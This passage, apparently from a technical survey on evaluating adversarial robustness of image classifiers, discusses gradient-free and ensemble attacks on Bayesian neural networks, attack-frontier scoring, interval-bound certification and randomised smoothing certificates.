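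Testing with cross-entropy alone would have made the defence in the second row look almost unbreakable. In the third row, FAB found no adversarial examples, leaving accuracy at 79.28%, the same as on unaltered images, while Square did better than either version of APGD. A search without gradients should not beat one with gradients, so this result suggests that the gradients are misleading. Square was the strongest attack, or tied for strongest, on all nine MNIST models.

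High accuracy under a gradient-free attack is poor evidence that a model is robust. One CIFAR-10 model kept 73.12% accuracy under Square, which is gradient-free, but only 7.19% under APGD, which uses gradients.

Models with random weights or random inputs need a modified suite, in which APGD averages 20 gradients at each point and uses only untargeted losses. Square accepts a change only if it helps on average over 20 passes, and the attack stops after 1,000 steps. Croce and Hein leave FAB out because it returns images very close to the decision boundary, where a slight variation in the classifier can undo the misclassification. With this version, accuracy was lower than reported in all nine tests of randomised defences, by more than 10 points in seven of them.

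For a Bayesian network that averages its members' probabilities, averaging 20 loss gradients raises the average of the members' losses instead of the loss of the averaged prediction. A better procedure is to fix the members, wrap them in one function that returns log p̄, and run the deterministic suite on that function. Returning log p̄ also avoids the double softmax. Even then, a general-purpose suite may miss weaknesses specific to averages, so specialised attacks such as MORA remain useful.

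### Gradient-free attacks on Bayesian networks

Yuan, Wicker and Laurenti (2020), in *Gradient-Free Adversarial Attacks for Bayesian Neural Networks*, began from the theory that loss gradients cancel over the posterior. They compared PGD with three attacks that do not need the BNN's own gradients:

- A zeroth-order attack estimates the gradient from the BNN's outputs, as ZOO does, and passes the estimate to PGD.
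- A surrogate attack trains an ordinary network to imitate the BNN's averaged predictions, then runs PGD on the imitation.
- A genetic algorithm starts with random perturbations in the ball. It repeatedly draws pairs, keeps the one with the higher loss, combines the winners and mutates some of the results.

On MNIST with ε = 0.1, networks sampled by HMC kept about 95% accuracy under PGD. The genetic algorithm was up to 40% more effective than PGD against these networks, and up to 30% more effective on FashionMNIST with ε = 0.05. On MNIST, the surrogate attack also did considerably better than PGD against HMC networks, while the zeroth-order attack did about as well as PGD.

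Yuan and colleagues took this to confirm that gradients are misleading to an attacker when the posterior is accurate. But their PGD baseline was weak, since it took five steps from one starting point and averaged the gradients of the networks' losses. Numerical saturation would produce much the same pattern, because it also defeats zeroth-order attacks but leaves the surrogate's gradients usable. Under either explanation, PGD missed perturbations that existed, so the networks' robust accuracy was below 95%.

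For the other inference methods on FashionMNIST, however, PGD was generally the strongest attack and the genetic algorithm was slightly weaker, as expected when gradients are informative.

### The distance to the best known attack

Scionis and colleagues measure how far an attack falls short of the best result from a large pool of attacks. They use minimum-norm attacks, which search for the smallest perturbation that causes an error, rather than searching a ball of fixed size. If the smallest perturbation found for an image has size 0.02, the image counts as robust at every radius below 0.02 and as misclassified at 0.02 and above. One run therefore estimates robust accuracy at every radius.

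The attack frontier is the curve given by the smallest perturbation that any attack in the pool found for each image. An attack's score is the area by which it lowers the accuracy curve, divided by the area by which the frontier lowers it. If the frontier removes an area of 4.0 and one attack removes 3.9, that attack scores 97.5%.

No single attack is best on every image, so the researchers divide a budget of forward and backward passes among several attacks. At each stage, their algorithm gives more passes to the attack that raises the score most per added pass. For l-infinity perturbations, the mean score on 13 models not used to choose the attacks rose from 99.29% with 4,000 passes per image to 99.57% with 12,000. With 12,000 passes, the combination matched or beat AutoAttack's score on ten of the 13 models. At AutoAttack's usual radius, however, AutoAttack lowered average accuracy by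 0.2 points more than the combination did.

A score near 100% means that the other attacks in the pool found little that this one missed. The attack could still be far from the true worst case, because every attack in the pool could miss the same perturbation. The pool contains only gradient-based attacks, and Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot faithfully evaluate defences that mask their gradients.

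They also propose a way to compare defences with less computation. More passes can only lower a model's curve, so they reject a new defence if its curve after 4,000 passes is already below an older defence's curve after 12,000. This rule is sensible for screening, but it doesn't prove that the new defence is worse, because both curves are upper bounds and a better attack might lower the older defence's curve even further.

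### Bounds from the other side

An attack shows how low the true class's averaged probability can go. A certificate shows that it cannot go below some value. Let p_i(y, δ) be member i's probability for the true class after perturbation δ. Then

min_δ (1/M) Σ_i p_i(y, δ) ≥ (1/M) Σ_i min_δ p_i(y, δ).

The right-hand side lets every member face its own worst perturbation, so the average of the separate minima is a safe lower bound.

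In the three-network example introduced with FGSM, the networks' separate minima at ε = 0.3 are 0.668, 0.546 and 0.043, which average 0.419. The attack reached 0.448, so the true minimum lies between 0.419 and 0.448. The attack raised the loss to 0.803, and no perturbation can raise it above 0.870. Averaging the networks' separate maximum losses would give a much looser limit of 1.383.

Repeating the calculation at smaller radii shows the limits of what a bound can decide. With two classes, the classifier is right as long as the average probability for the true class stays above 0.5.

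| ε | Lower bound | Average after the attack | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.550 | 0.561 | No perturbation can cause an error |
| 0.2 | 0.489 | 0.510 | Undecided |
| 0.3 | 0.419 | 0.448 | The attack causes an error |

In this example, the attack finds the true minimum at all three radii. The classifier is therefore robust at ε = 0.2, but the bound is too loose to prove it. The bound is loose because member 3's worst perturbation raises the first input value, while the other two members' worst perturbations lower it. The bound ignores the fact that the attacker must use one perturbation against all the members, so it becomes looser as their worst perturbations differ more in direction.

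### Interval bounds

For most networks, even one member's exact minimum is out of reach. Interval bound propagation (IBP) replaces it with a value that is certain to be no higher. It starts with the range of each input value in the l-infinity ball and calculates a range for every unit, layer by layer. If the inputs to a layer have midpoints μ and half-widths r, then a layer with weights W and biases b produces

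midpoints Wμ + b and half-widths |W|r,

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU is then applied to both ends of each range.

The ranges always contain the true values but are often too wide, because IBP does not account for how units depend on one another. Suppose two units both equal the same input, which lies between 0 and 1, and the next unit subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but IBP gives the range −1 to 1. Linear bound propagation (LBP) accounts for some of these dependencies, so its bounds are tighter but take more computation.

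*Bayesian Inference with Certifiable Adversarial Robustness* (Wicker, Chen and colleagues, 2021) bounds the averaged prediction by running IBP once for each sampled network, then averaging the lower bounds on the true class's probability and the upper bounds on each wrong class's probability. If the true class's averaged lower bound is above every wrong class's averaged upper bound, no perturbation in the ball can change the answer. This guarantee holds for a fixed set of networks, and becomes statistical if the classifier redraws its networks for every prediction.

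After standard training, the researchers could certify none of their MNIST networks at ε = 0.1, including the HMC-sampled networks that had resisted PGD. Training on PGD perturbations raised accuracy under PGD to about 80%, but certified accuracy remained zero. The bounds may be loose, so zero certified accuracy does not prove that a network is vulnerable. But the researchers point out that, without a certificate, a different attack might still succeed against the HMC networks.

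To get useful certificates, the researchers built the bound into training. They replaced the usual likelihood of a label with

0.25 × (probability on the original image) + 0.75 × (IBP's lower bound over the ball).

Weight settings that IBP cannot certify then fit the data poorly and receive less posterior probability. The best certified accuracies were:

| Images | ε | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
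| MNIST | 0.1 | 75% |
| FashionMNIST | 0.1 | 73% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1/255 | 50% |

The MNIST and CIFAR-10 figures come from SWAG, an inference method that fits a Gaussian distribution to the weights visited during ordinary training. The attack radius was 0.1 on MNIST, where 0.3 is usual, and 1/255 on CIFAR-10, where 8/255 is usual. Accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images was only about 60%.

The gap between a network's accuracy under attack and a certified lower bound on that accuracy limits how much the attack could have missed. The most resistant MNIST network in Croce and Hein's tests kept 93.96% accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 0.3 and had a verified lower bound of 93.32%, so a perfect attack could have lowered its accuracy by at most another 0.64 points. That model was a single network trained for certification, and no comparable bound is available for networks trained in the ordinary way.

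### Certifying the whole posterior

A certificate for M sampled networks does not cover the integral over all weights. Wicker, Patane and colleagues (2023) bound this integral in *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks*. They divide the space of weights into boxes and propagate each box through the network together with the whole ball of inputs. They multiply the resulting bounds by the box's posterior probability and add the results across boxes. For example, if boxes holding 80% of the posterior all give the true class a probability of at least 0.7, the average is at least 0.56, even if the remaining weights give that class zero probability.

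The paper distinguishes decision robustness from probabilistic robustness. Decision robustness means that the averaged prediction gives the same answer throughout the ball, and an attack on the average tests this. Probabilistic robustness is the probability that a single network drawn from the posterior gives the same answer throughout the ball.

One example used a Bayesian network trained to tell speed-limit signs from warning signs. For a picture of a speed-limit sign, the averaged probability of the right class was at least 0.81 for every image within 2/255, so no adversarial example exists in that ball. For a meaningless sign, neither class could reach 0.75 anywhere in the ball. This also certifies the network's uncertainty, which attacks such as PGD+ try to lower.

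Networks with about 5,000 parameters took less than a second to verify. With adversarial training, the method also produced useful certificates for convolutional networks with 471,000 parameters, which is still small for an image classifier. *BNN-DP* (Adams, Patanè and colleagues, 2023) works backwards through the layers and bounds the averaged prediction with piecewise linear functions. The paper reports bounds up to four orders of magnitude tighter than those of earlier methods, with a similar gain in speed.

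### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing, the vote over noisy copies of an input described earlier, scales to larger networks but changes the classifier. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ and the most frequent answer has probability p_A > 0.5, no perturbation with a Euclidean length below

R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A)

can change it, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, R is 0.64. In practice p_A comes from a finite sample, so the certificate holds with high probability rather than with certainty.

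Yang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *On the Certified Robustness for Ensemble Models and Beyond*, applied smoothing to ensembles by averaging the members' predictions on each noisy copy before counting the answers. On CIFAR-10, at a Euclidean radius of 1.5, the certified accuracy was 21.9% for a single network and 24.2% for an average of three. Training the three for large margins and diverse gradients raised it to 30.3%.

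Their theory also gives a condition for an average of smooth networks without added noise. Let m be the average margin by which the members' probabilities favour the true class over a wrong one, and let g be the gradient of m. If β limits how fast each member's gradients can change, the average resists every perturbation of Euclidean length below r provided that, for every wrong class,

r‖g‖₂ + βr² ≤ m.

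Because g is the gradient of the average, it is shorter when the members' gradients point in different directions. This condition therefore accounts for disagreement among members, unlike the bound from separate minima. But it needs a small β, which ordinary ReLU networks lack and smoothing helps to provide.

Smoothing with Gaussian noise mainly certifies Euclidean radii, but these can be converted to l-infinity radii. In d dimensions, no perturbation in an l-infinity ball of radius ε has a Euclidean length greater than ε√d, so a Euclidean certificate of R covers an l-infinity radius of R/√d. On CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues certified 20.3% accuracy for a smoothed ensemble at R = 2.0, which corresponds to an l-infinity radius of about 9.2/255. The ensemble's robust accuracy at the usual 8/255 is therefore at least 20.3%. On MNIST, the usual radius of 0.3 would require a Euclidean certificate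 of 8.4.

*CEAR* (Sadig, Maleki and colleagues, 2026) extends smoothing to another way of combining networks. It trains each member with a different amount of noise and gives more weight to members with higher certified accuracy. It also adds noise to obscure the gradients, so good results against gradient attacks are weak evidence that the defence works. Its certificate, which is again for Euclidean perturbations, does not depend on any attack.

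*Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) proves an upper bound on the expected error of a smoothed majority vote on new data, using the error on the training data and the size of the networks' weights. The bound describes average performance, so it does not certify any particular image.

*Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (Figueiredo, Mathiesen et al., 2026) deals with Bayesian networks and other random models that predict quantities instead of classes. The average of such predictions can be misleading. For example, if an approaching car will either turn now or wait, the average of the two predicted paths matches neither. The method clusters the noisy predictions, smooths each cluster separately, and then bounds the probability that the output stays within known regions under any perturbation up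 to a given Euclidean length.
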